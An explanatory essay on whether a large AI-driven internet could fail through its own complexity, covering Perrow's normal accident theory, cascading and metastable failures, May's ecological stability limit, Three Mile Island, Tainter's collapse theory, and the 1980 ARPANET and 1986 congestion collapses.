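# Can a large AI-driven internet system fail through its own complexity rather than an attack?

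## What it means for a network to fail through complexity

A large computer network fails through complexity when several small faults, each harmless alone, combine in a way that nobody foresaw and bring down much of the system. This differs from a failure caused by an attack, a broken vital part, or an operator's wrong command. Engineers and social scientists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. In its best-known version, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in some systems. The idea matters for the internet of 2026 because so many services run on shared cloud platforms, and because AI systems now write much of the software and send much of the traffic.

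### The vocabulary, at a road junction

After a week of outages in November 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported a comparison to a traffic jam by Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb. A traffic light stops working at a busy junction. Cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is gridlocked. With a few invented details, the junction can illustrate most of the terms engineers use.

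The spread of the jam is a cascading failure, in which each part that fails puts more load, or bad data, on the parts that remain. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, gives an example. A group of servers, cluster A, handles 1,000 requests a second. Cluster B fails, its traffic moves to A, and A now receives 1,200. A's output then falls well below the 1,000 it handled before, because its servers run out of memory or processing time, some crash, and others work on answers that arrive after the client has given up. Clients then repeat their requests, which adds to the load. The software that spreads traffic among clusters may next send the overflow to a third cluster and overload that one too. All this can take as little as a couple of minutes.

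Moving B's traffic to A is a failover, the automatic transfer of work from a failed part to a healthy one. Navigation apps do something similar when they send drivers down a parallel street. Failover usually keeps a service running, but it depends on the healthy part having room for the extra work.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Suppose the dark signal lets through ten fewer cars a minute than arrive, and the street behind it holds twenty. After two minutes the queue blocks the next junction, holding up drivers who weren't heading for the signal. If the street held three hundred cars, the queue would take half an hour to reach the junction, long enough for a police officer to arrive and direct traffic. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, lists the marks of a tightly coupled system: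 processing cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the people in charge either cannot see the resulting chain of events or cannot immediately make sense of it. For example, when a traffic light fails, the tailback could fill the street outside the repair depot and block the van of the technician who could mend it. The signal's designers did not expect traffic to delay its repair. Perrow's example is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so that two stages which look separate on the plan can disturb each other.

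The town's diversion signs might make matters worse. Suppose they have pointed for months into a lane that roadworks have narrowed to a single track. Nobody has noticed, because nobody follows the signs on ordinary days. This is a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions arise. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise that grew out of work on patient safety, Cook holds that complex systems always contain several such defects. Staff treat them as minor because none can cause a failure alone, and the mixture keeps changing as technology and working practices change.

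Engineers guard against single faults by adding spares. A second signal on the parallel street could help with the diverted traffic, but if both signals draw power from one cable, cutting that cable shuts off both. This is a common-mode failure, in which parts that should back each other up fail together because they share a cause. Multiplying the two signals' chances of failure gives the chance of losing both only if they fail independently. When they share a cable, the result is too low, which makes the danger easy to miss.

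Brittleness is good performance under expected conditions combined with abrupt failure outside them. A town can get drivers home sooner by tuning its traffic signals closely to the usual rush hour, but then there is no spare green time when a burst water main doubles the traffic on one approach. Similarly, Cook warns that new technology that removes frequent small failures often makes rare large ones possible. Because the large failures are slow to appear, engineers may have made several further changes by then, which makes it hard to see how any one change contributed.

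### Size, broken parts, mistakes and attacks

A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, when failures in it can interact in unexpected ways, regardless of its size. An assembly line may have a great many parts, but a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow classes both the assembly line and the post office as simple and loosely coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but when part of it gives way, the engineers can understand what has happened, even if they cannot stop it. A university is full of unforeseen interactions but rarely collapses, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision later. Perrow worried about systems that combine unforeseen interactions with tight coupling.

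Size matters indirectly. Ten parts can form 45 interacting pairs and 100 parts can form 4,950, so if any part can affect any other, a growing system soon has more combinations than anyone can test. But a line of 100 stations in which each affects only its neighbour has just 99 interacting pairs. The risk of failing through complexity depends on how many of the possible connections exist and how many of those the engineers know about.

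Most failures are simpler and come from one broken component. When a traffic signal goes dark, for example, its junction jams but traffic on the surrounding streets keeps moving. Perrow regards such component failures as preventable and far more frequent than system accidents, his term for failures that come from the unforeseen interaction of several small faults. He defined system accidents narrowly, excluding the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

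Human error is harder to separate from failure through complexity, because people work in every part of a large system and investigators tend to find them first. Suppose a police officer waves cars into the narrowed lane. Afterwards, this looks like the mistake that caused the gridlock, even though the officer was following the town's signs. Perrow observes that the lowest-ranking operators generally get the blame first, which lets an organisation retrain its staff without changing the system. Cook adds that anyone who knows the outcome will overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

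Perrow also points out that if investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody inspects the plants where A and B held and nothing went wrong. Any argument that an outage happened because engineers had used AI to write code has the same weakness, unless someone also counts the AI-written changes that did no harm. Fong-Jones made a similar point about the November outages, telling Walker that nobody notices when things go right.

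Failures can be sorted partly by whether they would have happened if nobody had intended harm, and whether any single fault was enough to cause them. An operator's mistake counts as a fault.

| What happens at the junction | Would it have happened had nobody intended harm? | Was a single fault enough? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal's power supply burns out and that junction jams | Yes | Yes | Component failure |
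| An operator loads the wrong timing plan and that junction jams | Yes | Yes | Human error |
| The signal fails, the signs lead into the narrowed lane, the tailback traps the repair van, and the district locks up | Yes | No | Failure through complexity |
| A vandal cuts the power to every signal in the district | No | Yes | Attack |
| A vandal cuts the power to one signal, and the signs, the lane and the trapped van do the rest | Not that day | No | Mixed case |

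Cook argues that every catastrophe in a complex system requires several faults, each necessary but sufficient only in combination, so no such accident has a "root cause". Taken literally, this would make nearly every large outage a failure through complexity, since even a plain programming error reaches the public only if testing misses it. A looser and more useful test is whether a competent engineer who had known about a single fault in advance would have predicted the wide failure. The answer is yes for an update that crashes every machine that installs it, but probably no for a bug that matters only when traffic surges while half the servers are down for maintenance.

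Dulac and colleagues note that accidents can also happen without any faults, when every component works as designed but the components interact in an unsafe way. For example, each driver who turns into a side street to avoid a traffic jam makes a sensible choice, but together they fill the side streets.

In the mixed case, the attacker only triggers the failure. The damage comes from systemic fragility that was already there, meaning a tendency of the whole system to fail widely from small causes. Such an event is good evidence that a network is fragile but no evidence that networks collapse without attackers. People also mistake unintended failures for attacks, because a flood of requests that overwhelms a website looks like an attack whatever its source. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) warns site owners that AI crawlers, the programs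 that collect web pages for AI companies, can strain servers and cause outages if nobody monitors them.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Warnings about collapse through complexity often conflate three claims. The most modest is that large outages occur without attackers, and a handful of well-documented cases is enough to establish it. First reports are weaker evidence than finished investigations, however, and the experts who told Walker that the November 2026 disruptions did not appear to involve hacking were speaking within days of the events.

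A stronger claim is that the likelihood or size of such outages grows with complexity. Striking cases can't settle this, because it is a claim about rates. A network that doubles its traffic and number of services will probably have more outages even if each service is as safe as before, so outage counts must be adjusted for growth. One theoretical reason to expect a rise is Cook's argument that the remedies organisations adopt after an accident usually make the system more coupled and complex, and so add latent defects.

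Dulac and colleagues think this kind of pessimism goes too far. They say Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (spare parts and backup systems), and they agree with him that it adds complexity and can even cause accidents. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling between parts. Their example is air traffic control, which was deliberately split into sectors with limited handoffs and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake in time. Perrow himself accepts that most systems become simpler or looser over the years. The disagreement is partly about whether people can build simpler, looser systems and partly about whether they will accept them, since complex and tightly coupled designs are often more efficient. A growing network therefore need not become more fragile, and finding out whether the internet has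 done so requires measurement.

The claim that such a failure could be lasting or catastrophic needs the most support. Outages that operators struggle to end are well known, but one that nobody can end would be very different. Google's engineers describe a service that ran normally at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Cutting demand to 9,000 will almost certainly not save it, because by then only a small fraction of the servers may be healthy. If that fraction is a tenth, demand has to drop to about 1,000 before the service can recover. Researchers call a failure that continues after its trigger is gone a metastable failure. In this example, engineers can still end it by temporarily turning away most users.

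Perrow's evidence on catastrophes shows that near misses can be fairly common while disasters stay very rare. Hundreds of chemical plants with the same destructive potential as the one in Bhopal had operated for decades, but only Bhopal's had caused a disaster on that scale, because mass death also required the right wind, a population close by, no warning and a poor emergency response. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had similar potential but happened to lack the other conditions. Whether a network outage becomes a disaster would likewise depend partly on how long it lasts and whether hospitals, banks and power companies can work without the network.

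### AI as operator, component and user

An "AI-driven internet" is the internet and its cloud services when AI systems write and change much of the software, form part of other services, and generate much of the traffic. At the junction, AI would write the signal's program, choose the length of each green light from inside the controller, and drive many of the cars. Much of the current discussion is about agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step.

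As an operator, AI has gone furthest in writing code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they reported that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. This figure is rough because developers estimated their own shares in broad bands, and the averages for the survey's three ways of writing code add up to 112%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Neither number measures how often AI systems change running services without a person's approval, which matters more for sudden failures.

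AI was still a limited part of internet systems in mid-2026. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found companies using agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write code, mostly within tight limits or with people checking the output. Few companies had deliberately connected several agents. The study raises two concerns about wider use, which correspond to common-mode and cascading failures. When a company runs many copies of one agent, they all share the same flaws and can fail in the same way. And because agents act at machine speed, a failure can spread faster than a person can intervene.

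The most quoted figure on AI as a user of the internet comes from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. In June 2026, bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in its data and humans made 42.6%, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). These figures cover Cloudflare's own network and not the whole internet, as The News International's *Cloudflare hits 10m developers, up from 7.4m* points out. Not all bots are AI, either. Shrivastava notes in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* that search-engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is running have always made up a significant share of traffic.

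The rate of growth may matter more than the share. AI agent traffic on the network of DataDome, a bot-detection company, rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests. This growth left capacity plans based on the previous quarter's averages out of date, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

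## 1972 to 1988: the first theories that complexity itself causes failure

Between 1972 and 1988, three researchers in unrelated fields argued that complexity alone can make a system fail. Robert May, a physicist working on ecology, used algebra. Charles Perrow started from a nuclear accident, and the archaeologist Joseph Tainter studied fallen empires. They meant different things by complexity, and only Perrow's version has been tested much against accident records.

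### May's limit on random connections

Many ecologists once assumed that forests and reefs were stable because they contained so many species. In 1972, Robert May tested this assumption using mathematical models of ecosystems with randomly chosen connections between species.

He started with S species at equilibrium, meaning that every population holds steady. If something disturbs one species and the others have no effect on it, it drifts back to its usual level at a rate that May set to 1. He then let the species affect one another. Any one species affects any other with probability C, known as the connectance. The effect is as likely to be helpful as harmful, and its typical strength is σ. If xᵢ is the distance of species i from its usual level, then

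dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ

The first term pulls the species back, and the sum adds up the pushes from all the others. May showed that in a large system a small disturbance almost surely dies away if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely grows if σ√(SC) is greater than 1.

The square root appears because the effects of species on one another partly cancel. Each species is affected by S × C others on average, and because those effects have random signs, a hundred of them add up to about ten times a single one. The proof uses the system's eigenvalues, which are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, explain that these rates fill a circle centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC). Once the radius passes 1, the edge of the circle crosses zero, and at least one pattern of disturbance grows.

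In May's model, the limit on σ depends on the number of connections per part. In a system of 100 parts with a connectance C of 0.1, about 10 others affect each part, and σ must stay below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 1,000 parts and the same connectance, about 100 others affect each part and the limit drops to 0.1. If the larger system's builders hold every part to 10 connections, C falls to 0.01 and the limit stays at about 0.32.

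The arrangement of the connections also matters. In May's example, a system of 12 species with 15% of the possible connections between them is almost never stable. If the same number of connections is confined to three separate groups of four species, the system is stable 35% of the time.

Rainforests are a problem for this theory, which gives large random ecosystems little chance of recovering from a disturbance. Jacquet (2016) points out that complex ecosystems are ubiquitous in nature. The usual reply is that real ecosystems aren't random, and Allesina and Tang calculated how much difference that makes. With C at 0.1 and σ at 0.5, a random system stays stable up to 40 species. If every interaction is between a predator and its prey, the limit rises to 302, because such pairs resist change. More hares feed more foxes, which then eat more hares. If the members of each pair either help each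 other or harm each other, the limit falls to 14.

However, non-random structure can also make a food web less stable. When Allesina and Tang arranged the predators and prey according to a standard model of who eats whom, the largest web with a 50% chance of being stable shrank from 314 species to 149. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of this literature, includes a version of the limit that becomes stricter when a few species have most of the connections.

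Computer networks contain both kinds of feedback. A client that repeats its requests when a server slows down makes the slowdown worse, while a client that waits longer between requests relieves it. By analogy with the ecological results, a large network should tolerate many more connections of the second kind than of the first. Going beyond analogy would be hard, because finding which side of May's line the internet is on would require measuring the strength of an enormous number of interactions. The mathematics also covers only small disturbances near an equilibrium, so it can show that a disturbance will grow, but not whether the result is a new equilibrium or a collapse.

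### Perrow's grid

Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and developed it into his 1984 book. In the book, he used no equation but sorted systems by whether their parts interact in expected ("linear") or unexpected ("complex") ways, and by how tightly the parts are coupled.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
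|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

Perrow lists several signs that a system has complex interactions. Its parts sit close together, share connections and feed back on one another, and its operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. Systems that are also tightly coupled are hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to consult and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but complex interactions require local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict short of a massive and inefficient redesign.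 He thought society should abandon or sharply scale back some of these systems if they could kill hundreds of people at once.

He later suggested financial markets and software failures as possible additions to the list of risky systems. Other writers have since applied the theory to AI, and David Manheim has extended the idea of fragility to civilisation as a whole.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

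The reactor had two loops of water. The first, kept under high pressure, carried heat away from the core. The second absorbed that heat, turned to steam and drove the turbine.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work attributes this to a false signal, probably caused by about a cup of water that had leaked from a seal. The turbine shut down within two seconds, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Emergency pumps started, but two valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that could have warned the operators.

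The first loop grew hotter because nothing was removing its heat, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve, as designed. The reactor also shut down automatically, though the fuel kept giving off heat, as it does for days after a shutdown. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. The control panel indicated that it was closed because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. All four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) came within the first 13 seconds.

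Cooling water was escaping through the relief valve, and high-pressure pumps came on to replace it. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The operators relied on a gauge in the pressuriser, a tank that cushions the first loop against shocks. Steam forming in the core made that gauge rise while the core was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the pumps.

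About 32 minutes in, instruments showed water leaving the core at more than 700°F (371°C), the top of their range. The operators assumed the instruments had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone who had just arrived at the plant helped the crew see what was wrong, but over half the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

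Perrow called this a system accident because the staff could easily have handled any of the four failures alone. Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group, agrees that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the valve had closed, if the operators had noticed that it hadn't, or if they had left the pumps running.

The Three Mile Island accident may have been foreseeable. Perrow himself describes earlier warnings in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had described almost exactly this sequence of events in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977. Two months before that, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the pumps. There was no damage, partly because the reactor was running at only 9% of its capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built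 both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened, 19 months after the first draft.

Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. American utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and no operator could have remembered them all in an emergency. No one could train for every combination of faults either. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position at any time.

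This is a good defence of the operators, but it doesn't show that the accident couldn't have been prevented. At least one engineer had worked out the dangerous combination, and others had seen most of it happen. The failure was in sorting the warnings. Organisations can get better at that, though perhaps never enough to catch every case.

### How safety devices can add risk

If any part of a system can affect any other, adding one device to 100 existing parts creates 100 new pairs that might interact. The device may still be worth adding, but its designers have to weigh the failures it prevents against those it introduces.

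The misleading light at Three Mile Island had been added to improve safety. Perrow reports that the relief valve had failed once before, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. The plant then installed a light, but chose a cheap one that showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. When the valve failed again, the light gave the operators a reason to believe it was closed. The alarms didn't help either, because so many were sounding and flashing that the operators had to turn some of them off.

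New procedures can have the same effect. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the high-pressure pumps running. Some months later, another plant followed these instructions with dangerous results, and the company moved back towards its old advice. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

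These cases establish that a safeguard can cause harm, but not that safeguards do more harm than good on average.

### Testing the theory on refineries

In his 1981 article, Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and expected about 16 more within five years. He also thought the worst accidents were rare enough that society would have another five or ten years before one happened. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, so the country has gone over four decades without a worse one. This is some evidence against Perrow's pessimism, but it isn't decisive. The industry changed its training, control rooms and regulation after 1979, and long periods without a severe accident are compatible with a theory about rare accidents.

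Oil refineries offer a better test of the theory, because there are many of them and they have small accidents often enough for researchers to count them. Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, noted that the theory had very rarely been tested since 1984. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he set out to turn Perrow's concepts into quantities that could be compared statistically across plants.

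In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, measuring reliability by the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf found a relationship between these releases and the resources available to a refinery (p = .01). If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one in a hundred samples. Wolf proposes that a plant's budget, as well as its chemistry, may cause tight coupling, since managers under financial pressure can remove slack.

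A study of the same sample, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, controlled for complexity and coupling and found that injury rates were also related to available resources. But it found that a refinery's capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with its releases or its injuries. Perrow's supporters could take this as a sign that buying more safety equipment doesn't help, but it is equally possible that refineries with bad records spend more because of those records, which would hide any benefit.

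The title of the 2002 paper overstates its findings. A refinery short of money may have less slack, as Wolf suggests, but it may also have older pipes and fewer inspectors. That would produce more ordinary component failures, which are outside the scope of Perrow's theory. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check each release and count those caused by several faults interacting. Wolf's figures support the narrower conclusion that a system's slack depends partly on money. This is relevant to cloud companies, which also decide how much idle capacity to pay for.

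### Perrow's critics and defenders

Critics often complain that Perrow's categories are too vague to test. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports that the theory has been criticized for defining its terms imprecisely and giving no criteria for measuring complexity. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a similar objection. Without an independent measure, analysts can wait until a system has had a surprising accident and then call it complex, so the theory can't be proved wrong. Sammarco, who worked on mining safety for the US government, tried to fix the theory by restating it in engineering terms.

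RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies the theory to aviation, raises the related difficulty that the interface between two components can itself count as a part of the system. On that view, an accident caused by an unexpected interaction is also a failure of one part, the interface, and the distinction between system accidents and component failures depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. Engineers can likewise describe the same software outage as an unforeseen interaction between two services or as a bug in the code that connects them.

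Another group of critics, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In high reliability theory, developed around 1990, they attributed these records to constant training, learning from experience, and a commitment to safety at every level. If they are right, good management can make up for a dangerous position on Perrow's grid. But air traffic control is a doubtful example, because its safety record may be due as much to the distance between aircraft, which loosens the coupling, as to the controllers' culture.

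Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who co-wrote the paper by Dulac and colleagues, rejects both positions and holds that better design can prevent such accidents.

Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island gives this view some support. The steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox reactors could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs. After the accident, the company also made the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, so that less depended on the relief valve. The coupling was therefore partly a design choice, and engineers changed it. Perrow would answer that engineers chose the tighter design for commercial reasons, because it let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, and that the same pressures will shape the next design.

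The political scientist Scott Sagan defended Perrow's theory in 1993 with a study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This should have been a good case for high reliability theory, given the stakes, but when Sagan compared the record with both theories, he found that it fit high reliability theory poorly. Training was ineffective, particular groups put their own interests ahead of safety, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lesson. Sagan also argued that backups can do more harm than good, because they make the system more complicated, lead each worker to assume that someone else is checking, and encourage managers to run the system faster.

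None of the near misses Sagan studied led to an accidental nuclear war, but near misses alone can't show how much of this was due to safeguards and how much to luck. The evidence on learning is a stronger objection to high reliability theory, which relies on organisations learning from their mistakes.

### Tainter on the rising cost of complexity

Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, focused more on the expense of complexity than on surprising interactions. He defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, taking no more than a few decades. In his account, societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and records, which someone has to pay for. They try cheap and general solutions first. Later solutions cost more and achieve less, so each one brings a smaller return.

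As a society becomes more complex, its benefits at first rise steeply. Past a level of complexity C₁, they still rise, but each addition brings less than the one before. The benefits peak at C₂ and then fall. By C₃ the society gets no more than it did at C₁, though it supports far more administration. A society past C₁ becomes vulnerable because it uses its reserves for everyday operations, leaving little for a drought or an invasion, and because its members begin to do better by breaking away.

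Rome is Tainter's best-known case. While the empire was expanding, conquered peoples paid for further conquests. By the time of Augustus, few profitable targets remained, and the empire had to pay for its army and administration out of each year's harvest. A plague in the 160s then killed up to a third of the people in some areas, and the empire also fought long wars against Germanic tribes. The emperors raised taxes and put less silver in the coins. The denarius, the coin used to pay the troops, averaged about 92% silver under Nero (54–68), 76% under Marcus Aurelius (161–180) and 58% under Septimius Severus (193–211).

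The army grew from just over 300,000 before 235 to between 500,000 and 600,000 under Diocletian and Constantine. This spending won no new land and only kept the empire going. Many overtaxed peasants did little to resist the invaders, and some welcomed them. The smaller Germanic kingdoms that replaced Roman rule in the west defended themselves better, at lower cost.

A theory of complexity has to explain why the eastern half of the empire survived. Tainter argues that the east had the resources to sustain its complexity. The west had about a third of the east's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. This is plausible, but it means that wealth and geography explain much of the east's survival. A historian could tell a similar story about plague, invasion and a long frontier without mentioning diminishing returns.

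Tainter expects to be accused of choosing convenient examples. One of his examples is the British Admiralty, whose officials and clerks increased from 4,366 to 33,574 between 1914 and 1967 while the navy's capital ships fell from 542 to 114. He replies that he is describing a common problem, not a law that governs every trend, and he tries to explain why returns decline in farming, research and administration. He also accepts that a new technology or source of energy can raise returns again for a time. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a society that does not collapse may have found a new technology or energy source. There is also no common unit for measuring all of a society's benefits, so nobody can tell in advance how close a society is to C₂.

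Other scholars dispute the theory's premises. In *Growth and Decline*, Roman and Palmer (2019) note a wider debate about what counts as collapse and how the idea applies to particular cases. Roman (2023) reviews numerous competing explanations in *Theories and Models*.

Tainter's process takes generations, so it can't explain how a network fails in minutes. His point about reserves applies more easily to networks. A company that uses its spare servers for everyday traffic saves money, but those servers are already busy when traffic surges or another group of servers fails.

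## 1980 to 1990: three network collapses without an attacker

The ARPANET, the young internet and AT&T's long-distance telephone network all collapsed without an attacker between 1980 and 1990, around the time Perrow and Tainter were developing their theories. Engineers who worked on each network published accounts of what happened.

### The ARPANET, October 1980

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, was the forerunner of the internet. Its nodes were small computers called Interface Message Processors, or IMPs. On 27 October 1980, almost every IMP lost contact with the others for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) describes the investigation from inside Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that operated the network.

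Each IMP regularly sent out a routing update, a short message listing its working connections and the delay on each. Any IMP that received a new update passed copies to all its neighbours, so the update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. To keep old updates from replacing new ones, each update carried a sequence number that counted from 0 to 63 and then went back to 0.

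Because the numbers go round in a circle, a larger number isn't always newer. An update numbered 2 that follows soon after number 62 is the newer of the two. The IMPs therefore treated update n as later than update m if

n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32

This normally worked because an IMP could send at most 12 updates a minute. It needed more than five minutes to go round the circle, and by then its old updates were long gone.

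On the day of the collapse, however, three updates from IMP 50 were circulating at once, numbered 8, 40 and 44. By the rule, 40 is later than 8, because the difference is exactly 32, and 44 is later than 40. But 8 is also later than 44, because 44 is larger by 36. An IMP that held update 8 would accept 40 and pass it on, then do the same with 44, then with 8 again. The updates circulated indefinitely, and processing them took up most of every machine's time and memory. The IMPs had no room left for the short messages that neighbours exchanged to test their lines, so they marked working lines as dead.

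Getting from update 8 to update 40 should have taken over two minutes, so the three should never have existed together. Rosen's team found the likely explanation by writing the numbers in binary: 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000. Changing one 1 to a 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. IMP 29, a neighbour of IMP 50, had faulty hardware that was dropping bits in this way. Update 44 was probably the only real one, and a faulty machine had corrupted it twice.

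Two safeguards could have caught the error. Each packet carried a checksum, a number calculated from its contents and used to detect changes. But an IMP resending an update rebuilt the packet from a table in memory, and the engineers had decided against checking the table at every use because of the overhead. The hardware could also detect dropped bits in memory, but the engineers had turned this feature off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine until someone visited it.

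Within an hour, the engineers worked out that they could restore the network by making every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Sending out such a patch normally took minutes, but this time it took hours because the engineers controlled the IMPs through the ARPANET itself. Restarting the machines one by one didn't help, since each picked up the bad updates again as soon as it reconnected.

As a permanent repair, they changed "≤" to "<" in the rule. Update 40 no longer counted as later than update 8, which broke the circle. Rosen would not guarantee that nothing related could happen again, and he was right, because the numbers 0, 20 and 41 form a circle even under the new rule. He wanted a more general defence, in which an IMP would detect when any high-priority process was using too much of the machine and put itself into a state from which engineers could restart it.

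### Congestion collapse, 1986

Computers on the internet send data in packets, and most use a set of rules called TCP to make sure the packets arrive. The receiver acknowledges each packet. If no acknowledgement comes within a certain time, the sender sends the packet again. Resending is right if the packet has been lost, but if it is only waiting in a queue, the second copy makes the queue longer.

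*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) named this danger "congestion collapse" more than two years before it occurred on the internet. Engineers at Ford Aerospace, where Nagle worked, deliberately caused it on the company's private network. Computers sent every packet several times, useful traffic fell to a small fraction of normal, and the network stayed in that state. Nagle warned that more memory would not solve the problem, because longer queues would delay the collapse but then hold even more duplicates.

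In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40, as Jacobson (1988) reported in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. At that rate, a page of 2,000 characters that had taken half a second to send would take nearly seven minutes.

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels found that badly set timers were causing the needless repeats. Round-trip times become much more variable as a network fills up. By Jacobson's estimate, they vary by a factor of 16 at 75% of capacity. The TCP specification suggested waiting for twice the average round trip before resending a packet, which is long enough only for loads of up to about 30%. Above that, senders repeated packets that were merely late. In a revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Jacobson and Karels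 put much of the blame on the programs that implemented TCP, because the obvious way of writing them could produce exactly the wrong response to congestion.

Jacobson used a simple equation to show how the queues grow. Let Lᵢ be the average queue during one short interval and N the normal load from new traffic. Let γ measure how much of the previous interval's load carries over, including the repeats it causes. Then

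Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

In an uncongested network, γ is close to 0 and the queue stays near N. If γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 2N, and if γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially. For example, when γ is 1.5, a queue of 100 packets grows to more than 1,100 after six intervals, even without new traffic.

To stop this growth, senders have to slow down at least as fast as the queue grows. Because the growth is exponential, they have to cut their traffic by a proportion each time rather than a fixed amount. Jacobson's rule, adapted from work by Raj Jain and colleagues, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, since packets were rarely lost for any other reason. Each sender has a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once, and halves it after a loss. Three losses in a row reduce a window of 32 packets to 4. While packets get through, the window grows by only one packet per round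 trip.

The increases are smaller than the cuts because a network fills quickly but drains slowly, so sending too much does more harm than sending too little. Jacobson argued that proportional increases would make traffic swing wildly, but he did not prove that small fixed increases were best. The rule needs no central control and took three lines of code. Jacobson and Karels also built a better timer, made senders wait longer before each successive retransmission, and made new connections start with a single packet instead of a burst.

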